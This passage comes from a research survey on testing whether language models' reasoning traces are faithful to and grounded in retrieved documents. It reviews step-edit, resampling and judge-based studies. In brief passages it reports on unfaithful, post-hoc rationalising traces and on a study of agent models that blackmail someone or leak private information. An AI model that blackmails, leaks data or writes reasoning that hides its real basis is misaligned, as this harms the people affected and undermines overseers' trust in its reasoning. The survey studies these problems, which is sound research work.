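|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
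| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |

Flagging every step would give an F1 of about 55 for finding unsupported steps, if the score treats those steps as the positive class. The best judges score much higher than that, and the small ones score lower. The list of error types also helps, since Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 without it. Judges would probably score higher on ordinary traces, because Pham and colleagues picked hard cases, and newer models may also do better. Still, a judge with all the documents can make a fair number of mistakes about support.

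Two reasonable checks can also disagree when they have the same record. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based grounding check with a judge that had the question, the full log of tool use and the answer. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, hardly more than the 75% or so expected by chance at those rates. These figures imply that both accepted the same answer in only about 2.5% of runs, so the rule rejected most of the answers that the judge accepted. This doesn't fit the paper's explanation that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. It's unclear which check was closer to the truth.

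### Comparing words with the retrieved documents

A much simpler program can also get useful information from the documents. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) ran search agents eight times on each question and looked for a way to pick the best answer. One existing method, DeepConf, weights each run by the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. This works poorly for search agents, because a model assigns high probability to words it copies from a document, even when the document is irrelevant.

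Kook and colleagues instead measured how many of the answer's words appear in a retrieved document:

w = max over *d* of |T(P) ∩ T(d)| / |T(P)|

T(P) is the set of tokens in the written answer, T(d) is the set in document *d*, and the program uses the best-matching document. On a benchmark of 830 questions, this score separated correct from wrong runs with an AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.837 for DeepConf. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Weighting votes by overlap gave the right answer on 71.1% of questions, compared with 65.7% with DeepConf and 62.0% with a plain majority vote.

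Kook and colleagues tested whether the overlap reflected the evidence. They subtracted the average score of wrong runs from that of correct runs, then measured how this gap changed when they shuffled the documents.

| What the program compared | Gap between correct and wrong runs |
|---|---|
| Each answer with its own run's documents | 0.080 |
| Each answer with another run's documents, same question | 0.080 |
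| Each answer with documents from another question | 0.025 |
| Random tokens of matching length | 0.002 |

The last two rows show that answer length explains almost none of the gap and that most of it depends on having documents about the right question. In the second row, swapping documents between runs of the same question changed nothing, so the gap doesn't depend on which documents the agent read in a given run. This result is harder to interpret because an answer written from memory could score just as well if the search had returned a page with the same names and dates.

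Kook and colleagues say the gap is unchanged because runs of the same question retrieve similar relevant documents. This may be only part of the explanation, because correct runs found 94% of the key documents on average and wrong runs only 31%. Much of the gap may come from the difference between easy questions, where nearly every run succeeds, and hard ones, where nearly every run fails. Swapping documents between runs of the same question would not remove that difference. It would help to know whether the improvement in voting also remains after the swap.

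Like ROSCOE's similarity score, this score doesn't test entailment. For example, "The Halden plant is in Sweden" would score 0.83 against document 2. At least one run was correct on 616 questions, but the vote still chose a wrong answer on 26 of them. In 24 of those 26, a wrong run had retrieved documents on the right topic and drawn the wrong conclusion. The program also ignores the reasoning trace and scores only the final written answer. So the AUC is good evidence that the retrieval log helps predict correctness, but it provides little evidence about whether the reasoning rests on the documents.

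### Leaving the documents out on purpose

Some researchers deliberately withhold the documents from the judge. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) sample 16 traces per question, weight each trace's answer by a quality score, and answer only if the leading answer's share of the total weight clears a threshold. In one version, a judge scores each trace after seeing the question and the trace. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several passages, the model has the passages when it writes the trace, but the judge doesn't. Gu and colleagues want the judge to assess the reasoning, not the factual grounding, and shorter prompts also save money over many calls.

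This is reasonable for mathematics problems, where the question usually contains every premise. It's also reasonable when a separate check covers the facts, or when the score only helps to choose among answers and is calibrated against known ones. Gu and colleagues calibrate theirs on 200 questions with known answers. Their method limits the average rate of confidently wrong answers, provided that new questions resemble the calibration questions. The limit holds even if the score is useless, though the system would then abstain more often.

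This limit applies only to answers, though, and a correct answer can come from unsupported steps. Gu and colleagues argue that the trace is already grounded in the passages because the model had them when it wrote the trace. But models misread and ignore passages, so a check of support has to establish that grounding rather than assume it. In their HotpotQA prompt, they also tell the judge to approve reasoning that leads to a "correct, well-supported answer", but without the passages the judge can only decide this from its own memory.

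Abstaining improved accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA. The missing passages may be part of the reason, but they can't be the only reason, because the gains were also small with a score based on the original model's token probabilities. Running the same judge with and without the passages would show how much they matter.

Inference and fact are also harder to separate than this design suggests, because without the passage a judge can't detect several of GRACE's inference errors, such as breaking a rule the passage states. A judge without documents can confirm only that the conclusions follow from the premises as the trace states them. The trace that puts the plant in Bergen would pass, although no document mentions Bergen.

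### What a rerun requires

With the full generation context, a judge can assess support, if imperfectly. Even a perfect judge couldn't establish grounding this way, because a step that the model remembered from training can read exactly like one it took from document 2. That still takes an evidence edit and a rerun, which are possible only if the developer has stored enough to repeat the original run:

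- the complete prompt as the model received it, including system instructions, earlier messages and anything a template inserted;
- the text of each retrieved passage, in its original order and after any truncation, since a web page behind a saved link may change;
- every tool call and its output;
- the raw trace and the answer;
- the exact model version and sampling settings.

Zhao and colleagues show that part of this is practical. For 512 questions, they kept the question, the search call and the retrieved documents fixed and had a model write only a new answer. They did this to train and evaluate the model, but a tester could use the same setup to edit one document and compare the results.

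Agents that keep searching are harder to rerun. After reading that the plant is in Sweden, an agent might send a query it never sent in the original run, so the log would have no result for it. The tester then needs a copy of the whole searchable collection, such as the simulated company in GroundEval. If the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, a tester can still edit the documents and compare the answers, but can't see which steps of the trace changed.

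## Editing the steps and watching the answer

Most experiments on reasoning traces use step edits, and they follow roughly the same procedure:

1. A model writes a trace and an answer, and the researchers store both.
2. They split the trace into steps, usually at the ends of sentences or at blank lines.
3. They choose a step and delete it, alter it or cut the trace off there.
4. They put the edited trace back after the original prompt, and either ask for the answer straight away or let the model go on reasoning.
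5. They compare the new answer with the stored one.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the steps after the edit. In the pump example, suppose the researchers change "Norway" to "Sweden" in the step about the plant. If they keep the conclusion, "the pump therefore comes from Norway", the model can copy its answer from it. If they cut the conclusion and ask for the answer, the model has to get it from the false step, from document 2 or from memory. If they let the model continue its reasoning, it may correct the false step.

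| Edit | What the researchers do | What they hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove one step | All other steps, including any that repeat its content |
| Altered number | Change a value in one step | The steps before it, and sometimes those after it |
| Inserted error | Add or substitute a false step | The steps before it, and sometimes those after it |
| Paraphrase | Reword one or more steps | The content, if the rewording is accurate |
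| Truncation | Cut the trace after a chosen step | The steps before the cut |
| Resampling | Have the model write the rest many times | Everything up to that point, with nothing artificial added |

The prompt stays the same in every row, documents included.

If the answer changes after a step is edited, and the model still gives the original answer without the edit, the written steps affect the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the trace, used the same information from another step, or corrected the edited step.

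### The experiments of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this work in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 reasoning traces per question.

In the truncation test, each trace was cut after every sentence in turn, and the model was asked for its answer. The score was the area over a curve showing how often the answer matched the original as more of the trace was kept. An area of 0 means that the answer never changed. The area ranged from 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, to 0.02 on easy school science questions. Inserting a mistake and letting the model continue put the eight question sets in nearly the same order, with areas from 0.52 to 0.07.

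The low values aren't surprising, because the model got 96% of the easy science questions right with or without a trace and so had little need of one. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after reaching its conclusion. They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

In one of their examples, the inserted mistake contradicts the prompt. The question states that 30% of an imaginary people own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20% in the trace. The model continued from the false figure and got 6%, which was not among the options. It then picked 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. The prompt still contained the true figure, so this is good evidence that the answer to that question depended on the written step.

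Two further tests checked whether the trace helped in ways other than its stated reasoning. With rows of dots in place of the trace, the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the model wasn't storing information in its choice of words.

Traces averaged four sentences in 2023, but current models can write hundreds of steps. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train them to reason, rewarding correct answers. In a newer version of the dots test, Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole trace with a single "..." because they found repeated dots less reliable. They count a trace as faithful if the answer then changes. Such a change shows that the answer depended on something in the trace, but doesn't show which part.

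### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models, including some of the strongest available early in the year, on up to six tasks. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that bring back the original answer when the model sees no other step. They combine the two into one score:

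SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

SLRC stands for step-level reasoning capacity. It is 1 if every step is necessary and no step is enough on its own. The table shows results, in percent, for classifying reviews as positive or negative and for solving GSM8K arithmetic problems.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Arithmetic: necessity | Arithmetic: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
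| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes the difference.

The low necessity scores don't establish this. The prompts in both tests repeat the original input, so even the one that tells a model to answer "based ONLY on" one sentence includes the full review. GPT-5.4 can presumably classify a review from the full review alone, so its 98% sufficiency score may have nothing to do with the sentence.

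Redundancy could also explain low necessity. If five sentences each note that a review is negative, removing one won't change the answer, even if the model uses all five. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation. They argue that if *k* separate lines of reasoning each suffice for the answer, necessity can't exceed 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply an absurd 1,000 lines. But the bound only implies that *k* is at most 1,000, and two fully separate lines would already reduce necessity to zero.

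The results for o4-mini are odd in the opposite direction. Deleting one sentence changed its verdict on a review 88% of the time. Given one sentence and the review, it returned to its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, although guessing between the two verdicts would match the original about half the time. Perhaps o4-mini often gave no readable verdict, and the scoring program counted that as a change. Errors in reading answers can have effects this large. On a news classification task, fixing one such error cut the rate at which deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer from 73% to 3.5%. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's raw trace, so the deleted sentences came from its visible response, and the model could reason again before each new answer.

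Comparing each model with itself is more convincing. On artificial reviews with a single clue, necessity was 3% for Claude Opus, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. On reviews with conflicting clues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story", it rose to 35%, 28% and 30%, respectively. Steps seem to matter more when the input doesn't make the answer obvious.

Deleting single steps can't show whether the trace as a whole matters, because a trace can be useful even if no single step in it is indispensable. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the arithmetic problems with a trace and 2% without one, yet deleting one step hardly ever changed its answer. The 2% may be too low, since Kimi also scored only 3%, far below guessing, when asked for a direct verdict on reviews.

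### Measuring confidence instead of the answer

An edit can make a model less sure of its answer without changing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. They corrupt one step, cut everything after it, and compare the lead of the correct answer before and after:

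LD = (logit of the correct answer − highest logit of any other token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

NLDD stands for normalized logit difference decay. If the correct answer's lead falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. It is 0 if the lead stays the same, and negative if the lead grows.

S is the typical spread of the model's logits on intact traces. Ye and colleagues include it to compare models whose logits have different scales, but it cancels out of the second formula because both leads have the same S. Dividing by the clean lead is what makes the models comparable.

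They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples per task, keeping only those the model had answered correctly. A typical edit on GSM8K changed "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". NLDD on GSM8K was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words, NLDD was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma, though Gemma got 99% of the puzzles right.

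Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that its trace rationalizes an answer the model already had. That is possible, because PrOntoQA prompts list the facts and rules, so a model can solve the puzzle from the prompt even when a step misstates a rule. But the wording of the edits could also explain the score. They turn statements such as "every wumpus is a zumpus" into "no wumpus is a zumpus", and the added negation could push the model toward "False", which would increase the lead wherever "False" is correct.

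The study's best-known result is a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the trace, after which steps supposedly have little or negative influence. The horizon is the step with the highest average NLDD, not counting the first. In the paper's table, it falls from 62% to 100% of the way through the trace, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task are within the stated range. In two cases it is the last step, so no steps come after it. The definition also guarantees some decline after the horizon, because every later value must be lower than the maximum.

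Cutting the trace also makes NLDD harder to interpret, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. A low NLDD can mean that the model didn't rely on the corrupted step, or that the earlier steps were already enough. A large drop shows that the end of the trace affected the model's confidence, but the error, the missing later steps, or both may have caused it.

### What models do with a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also alter one step and cut the rest, but then have the model continue. They start only from traces with correct answers, and sort the continuations into three types:

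- bypass, where the model carries on correctly without mentioning the error;
- self-correction, where it points out the error and recovers;
- propagation, where it ends with a wrong answer.

Bypass and self-correction are hard to tell apart. Among continuations that ended correctly, the share graded as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the grading prompt. Propagation depends on the final answer, so the choice of grading prompt doesn't affect it. The table shows how often propagation occurred.

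| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, propagation is far more common on tasks they find hard. The type of edit doesn't explain the difference. GSM8K edits altered numbers or operations while most others altered text, but when Jia and Mu altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, Gemma's propagation rate was 64.5%. Within MMLU, where the format and the edits are the same, it ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts. Earlier errors also propagated more often. Across all tasks, 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through a trace propagated, compared with 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through.

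Propagation shows that the edit changed the answer, but not necessarily that the model adopted the false statement, because on a hard question any change to the reasoning might have led to a wrong answer. All seven of Jia and Mu's edits introduce errors, so a harmless edit would be a useful control. The 40.9% propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample from that set, people counted 24% of continuations as propagation, compared with 44% in the original labels, mostly because the scoring program had misread answers that were words or letters. The harder arithmetic problems have whole-number answers, so they should be less prone to this error.

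Jia and Mu argue that making the model continue, instead of asking for its answer in a new turn, stops it from working the answer out again from the question. This seems wrong, because the question remains in the context. In their own example of a self-correction, "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", the edit changed a number stated in the prompt, so the model could recover by looking it up. Repairing a false intermediate result takes more work, because the model has to redo a calculation. Separate rates for numbers copied from the problem and numbers the model calculated would show how much of the gap between easy and hard tasks comes from this difference.

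### How often models recover

Models trained for long reasoning usually recover from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited correct traces from nine such models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. The seven types of edit included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a passage from Wikipedia. After each edit, the model continued the trace eight times, and the researchers counted a problem as robust if at least five continuations reached the correct answer.

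Most models scored close to 100% on most edits. With edits 30% of the way through, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was robust on 65.3% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model on 94.0% and QwQ-32B on 99.3%. QwQ-32B scored 97.1% when it continued the smallest model's edited traces, while the smallest model scored 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore depends much more on which model continues the reasoning than on which model wrote the earlier steps. Every model had solved every problem beforehand, so recovery may be less common on problems near the limits of a model's ability.

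When they recovered, the models often wrote new steps to repair the damage. Their answers may depend on those steps, so the recoveries don't show that the models didn't use their traces. After an invented fact about two-digit numbers, for example, one model wrote an objection, restated the condition given in the problem and continued from there. As in Jia and Mu's example, the prompt still contained the information needed to solve the problem.

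There is also direct evidence that the wording of the trace matters. In one condition, where the edit inserted the start of an unrelated trace early on, adding the word "Wait" after the edit raised the share of robust logic problems by 20.5 percentage points. Paraphrasing, which had made little difference in 2023, caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of doubt. About 15% of sentences in unedited traces express doubt about the reasoning so far. After a paraphrase, this fell to about 8%, and most models' traces became much shorter. The explanation is plausible, but paraphrasing is also the only edit that rewrites the whole trace up to the chosen point, while the others change only the last step.

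Checking only the final answers would miss some of these effects. Inserting a Wikipedia passage made QwQ-32B's traces 167% longer on average, even where the final answers were the same.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, with and without errors. Wrong arithmetic lowered the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, while unnecessary extra steps lowered it by at most 6%. Wrong arithmetic affected larger models much less. The partial solutions came from the dataset, so the experiment tests how models treat reasoning that someone else wrote, which may differ from how they use their own.

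### When the model changes course without explaining

A model may also continue from a false premise, reach the correct answer anyway and never explain the change. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) count this as unfaithful. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, each with plausible but flawed reasoning written by OpenAI's o3. They put this text at the start of the model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compare the result with a normal run.

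A model passes if both runs are consistent and the inserted text changes either the position taken in the new reasoning or the final answer. A run is consistent if any change of position comes with an explanation that identifies the problem. Han and colleagues test only cases where the inserted text contradicts the model's normal position.

Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, including cases where the model corrected the inserted text without saying so. Pass rates were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a calculation has to return to the right steps to reach an answer at all, whereas a legal argument can proceed in several ways.

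Under these rules, a model also fails if it openly rejects the flawed text and returns to its original position, because the insertion changed neither its reasoning nor its answer. A reader would probably call that good reasoning, so the 49.7% doesn't measure how often models ignore their reasoning. Most failures are of other kinds, but counting open corrections separately would make the total easier to interpret.

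RFEval includes tasks with evidence, such as judging claims against a table (58% pass rate) or answering from a passage of medical text (52%). The table or passage stays in the prompt, so a model may drop the flawed reasoning because it checked the source.

Han and colleagues disagree with Basu and Chakraborty about reinforcement learning. In two families of models with 7 billion parameters, they compared versions trained only on worked examples with versions that then had reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the pass rate fell from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. This is better evidence than Basu and Chakraborty's because each comparison stays within one family. Basu and Chakraborty rely heavily on o4-mini's strange scores and on two distilled DeepSeek models, which learned from the outputs of another model that had been through reinforcement learning.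 But the two studies measure different things, and a model could depend more on its steps while explaining its corrections less often.

Tests of this kind are hard to run on closed models. Some providers check that nobody has altered the stored reasoning. When Han and colleagues instead pasted the flawed text into a conversation, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

### Importance measured by resampling

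All of these edits put text into the trace that the model might never have written there. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by resampling. At each point in a trace, they have the model write the rest 50 times and count how often it reaches its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability, which they call its advantage:

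A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, s is the prompt with all the steps so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability of the original answer before the model writes that step, and Q(s, a) is the probability afterwards. With 50 samples, each estimate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so Du and colleagues look for lasting shifts across many steps instead of testing each step separately. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

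Such steps are rare. In mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was even lower when the model used its longer thinking mode. In one geometry problem, a step suggesting an error in the setup had no effect on the probability of the final answer, but a later step that read almost the same, suggesting an error in the coordinates of one point, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

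Du and colleagues then tested whether judges could find the consequential steps by reading the trace. They scored the judges on finding these steps without flagging too many others. The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the measurements would allow. Training on measured examples helped, but mostly for traces that ended in wrong answers. On traces with correct answers, the trained judges reached only 10% to 20% of the possible score.

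A step with no advantage can still be necessary. In the pump example, the model would probably write that the Halden plant is in Norway in nearly every sample. The probability of the answer "Norway" would be close to 100% both before and after that step, so the step's advantage would be close to zero. Replacing "Norway" with "Sweden" in the step might still change the answer. Resampling measures how much a step changes the answer's probability from what it was before the step, while inserting an error tests what happens to the answer when the step is false.

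The prompt can also fix the answer before the reasoning starts. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal stories and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces had a consequential step. Documents that state the answer could well have the same effect.

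## Why an edit to one step can miss the evidence

Step edits test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning rests on the documents. A model whose answers rarely change may still be reasoning from its documents. Nandi and colleagues warned that step edits may miss grounding, but didn't explain how. Step edits can mislead about grounding in at least six ways. Some make a well-grounded model look as if it doesn't use its documents, and others make a model that doesn't use its documents look well grounded.

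In what follows, the step score is the share of step edits that change the answer.

### The edit comes too late

A step edit can't test where a step came from, because the edit comes after the model has written the trace. If a researcher changes "Norway" to "Sweden" in the pump trace, a model that remembered the plant's location from training could answer "Sweden" as readily as one that had read document 2, and would get the same high step score. That score would overstate how well the first model's reasoning is grounded in the documents. The score can also be too low, because a model might copy its steps carefully from the documents but take its answer straight from document 2, in which case editing a step wouldn't change the answer.

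Wang and colleagues define these links separately for the small arithmetic models. Let e₁ be the prompt, e₂ the written step and f̂₂(e₁, e₂) the model's answer after both.

- In stepwise reasoning, f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂), where f₂ gives the correct result of the step. The answer depends only on the step.
- In skip-step reasoning, f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁), where f gives the correct result of the prompt. The answer ignores the step.

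They count a model as perfectly faithful only if it reasons stepwise and writes a correct step for every prompt. Editing a step tests only whether the model reasons stepwise. To check whether its steps are correct, they give it 1,000 different prompts, which amounts to varying the evidence. This works well in arithmetic, where the correct step changes from prompt to prompt and a model has to read the prompt to get it right. With documents, a model may already know the facts, so it could write a correct step without using the document.

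A perfectly stepwise model would also answer "Sweden" after the edit, even though document 2 contradicts that answer. It would get the highest possible step score, but most people who supply documents would prefer a model that checks the documents.

### Repeated facts

A longer pump trace might place the plant in Norway, then repeat this in the conclusion and in a final check. If a researcher changes one mention, the other two still give Norway as the location, so the answer probably stays the same. The step score then understates grounding, since all three mentions may have come from document 2.

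In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. The traces follow a fixed template, so a trace for 111 + 435 contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed one or both mentions of the intermediate sum (here 511) and checked whether the next sum (here 541) changed to match.

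| Edited mention of the intermediate sum | Next sum follows the edit |
|---|---|
| First only | 9.4% |
| Second only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

After calculating the final sum, the template repeats it twice. Changing only the last repeat never altered the model's output, but changing both repeats altered it 99.2% of the time. Someone who edited only the last repeat would have wrongly concluded that the output didn't depend on the trace.

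Ordinary traces are less regular than this template, but they seem to have the same problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or rewording a single step rarely made a meaningful difference, and attributes this to the model recovering the answer from other steps. The last line may matter most, since Li and colleagues found that, for two Qwen3 models answering questions from documents, it alone gave accuracy within 2 percentage points of the full trace. An edit to an earlier step usually leaves that line in place.

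### Recovery and open correction

Even if an edit removes every mention of Norway from the trace, document 2 still mentions it. If the model looks the fact up there again, it will give its original answer and get a low step score, even though it used the evidence. The model could also recall the fact from memory and give the same answer, in which case the result wouldn't show whether the original step came from document 2.

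In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about made-up names, so that it couldn't answer from memory, and asked questions that required chaining two to six of the facts. When they changed one step of the model's reasoning and had it continue, the final answer changed to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of 873 cases. The true fact was in the prompt the whole time, so models don't always recover from an edited step even when they easily could.

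Recovery was more common with real documents. Li and colleagues took reasoning traces that had led to correct answers and replaced the answer in each with the title of an irrelevant document. With all the documents still in the prompt, 40% to 64% of the answers became wrong, depending on which of four Qwen3 models they tested. The others stayed correct, but this edit alone doesn't show whether the models recovered those answers from the documents or from memory.

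Sometimes the model openly corrects the edit. After reading that the plant is in Sweden, it might write "Wait, document 2 says Norway" and carry on. A well-grounded model should do this. But because the answer hasn't changed, the test counts the correction as evidence that the model ignores its written reasoning, which again makes grounding look weaker than it is.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) noted that researchers generally took recovery from an error as a sign of unfaithfulness. They proposed counting a recovery as faithful if the model identifies the error and as unfaithful if it never mentions one.

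In the addition experiment, Kang and colleagues had people label 60 continuations written after an edit. The model explicitly corrected the error in 44 of them (73.3%) and followed it to a wrong answer in two. In the other 14, it reached the right answer in less straightforward ways. For example, when an edit replaced 100 with 500 in the working for 252 + 175, the model subtracted 325 to get back to 427. The step score counts the model as using its reasoning in only the two cases where it followed the error. Kang and colleagues object that explicit corrections and followed errors are both consistent with real reasoning, although only followed errors change the answer.

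They also warn against taking corrections at face value, because a model that already has the answer might write a correction to justify it. In the pump example, the model could remember where Halden is and still write "document 2 says Norway".

### Text the model would not have written

After reading document 2, a model would hardly ever write that the Halden plant is in Sweden. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the new text at that point, and on-policy if it could have. Most handmade edits are off-policy, so a model's response to them may not reflect how it treats its own steps.

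Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds in scenarios where a model acting as an agent can blackmail someone or expose their private information. They inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on how often the models did either. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model rewrite the step many times and kept versions with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence the behaviour disappeared. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. Naturalness may not be the only cause of the difference, because two sentences that both express doubt can differ in other ways, including the strength of their objection to the plan.

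Kang and colleagues have more direct evidence that an edit changes how a model works. A model's attention pattern determines how much it draws on each earlier token. After they edited the second mention of the intermediate sum, the next sum followed the edit 21.1% of the time. When they forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited runs, this rose to 73.3%. With patterns from other edited runs it was 14.7%, so forcing alone doesn't explain the rise. Changing the number seems to have made the model rely on it less. The result covers one model on one simple task, but it's a serious problem for any test that infers normal behaviour from edited traces.

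Editing may also be partly responsible for silent repairs, where a model corrects an error without saying so. After planting flawed reasoning, Han and colleagues found many cases where the model changed course without explanation. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for silently corrected errors in unedited traces in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, and found them only where the model had probably seen the problem in training. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

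The step score will be too low if the model disregards the edited text, but odd text can raise the score by disrupting a model that never relied on the original step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane worry that a model may just be reacting to an inconsistent transcript. When they changed the model's internal representation of a step instead of its text, the answer changed in 76.9% of cases, about 11 percentage points less often than with text edits. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the steps, whereas the addition experiment suggests that text edits understate it. Both conclusions could be right for their own tasks, since one model mostly accepted the edits and the other mostly noticed them.

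Neither keeping nor regenerating the steps after the edit easily solves this problem. Chang (2026) points out in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* that keeping them produces a combination the model would not have written, while regenerating them can produce a trace so different from the original that the two are hard to compare.

### A consistent fabrication

In the earlier trace that attributes the pump to a plant in Bergen, document 1 contradicts the first step, but each later step follows from the ones before it. A score that only compares neighbouring steps, such as the coherence component of MarODE, therefore cannot reveal the contradiction.

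A step edit doesn't expose the problem either. If a researcher changes "Bergen is in Norway" to "Bergen is in Sweden", the model may well answer "Sweden". The high step score then makes the trace look well grounded, even though it starts from a plant that appears in neither document.

A consistency check can do better if it also looks for the source of each new fact. In *VeriCoT* (2025), a program translates each step into logic and tests whether it follows from earlier statements. If the step neither follows from nor contradicts them, a language model looks for supporting premises in the context or in common sense. The Bergen claim should fail here, because neither the documents nor common sense supports it. Even with this search, the method checks for support rather than grounding.

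### Two models in the wrong order

These problems can do more than add noise. They can reverse a ranking, as the following invented numbers show.

Model G writes its traces from the documents and checks the documents again before answering. When a researcher edits a step, the model uses the documents to correct it 80% of the time, so its answer changes 20% of the time. Its answer changes 95% of the time when the researcher edits a document instead and has the model start again.

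Model U writes its reasoning from memory and then follows it closely. Its answer changes after 90% of edits to a reasoning step but after only 5% of edits to the evidence.

| Model (invented figures) | Answer changes after a step edit | Answer changes after an evidence edit |
|---|---|---|
| G | 20% | 95% |
| U | 90% | 5% |

The step test ranks U far above G, but the evidence test ranks G above U. Rescaling the step scores would not fix this, because their order is wrong.

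The step test also gives G a lower score when it improves. Suppose its developers train it to check the documents more carefully, so that it repairs 95% of step edits instead of 80%. Its step score falls from 20% to 5%, because the test counts in G's favour only the cases where it accepted a false step that a document in its prompt contradicted.

A model can have a high step score and still be well grounded. In the experiment with invented names, Qwen3-4B couldn't have remembered the facts, so it had to get its correct steps from the prompt, yet it also followed most edits to its steps. A model could also score low on both tests by answering from memory, regardless of what the documents and the trace contain. So the step score alone isn't enough for even a rough estimate of how well grounded a model is.

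### Editing more of the trace

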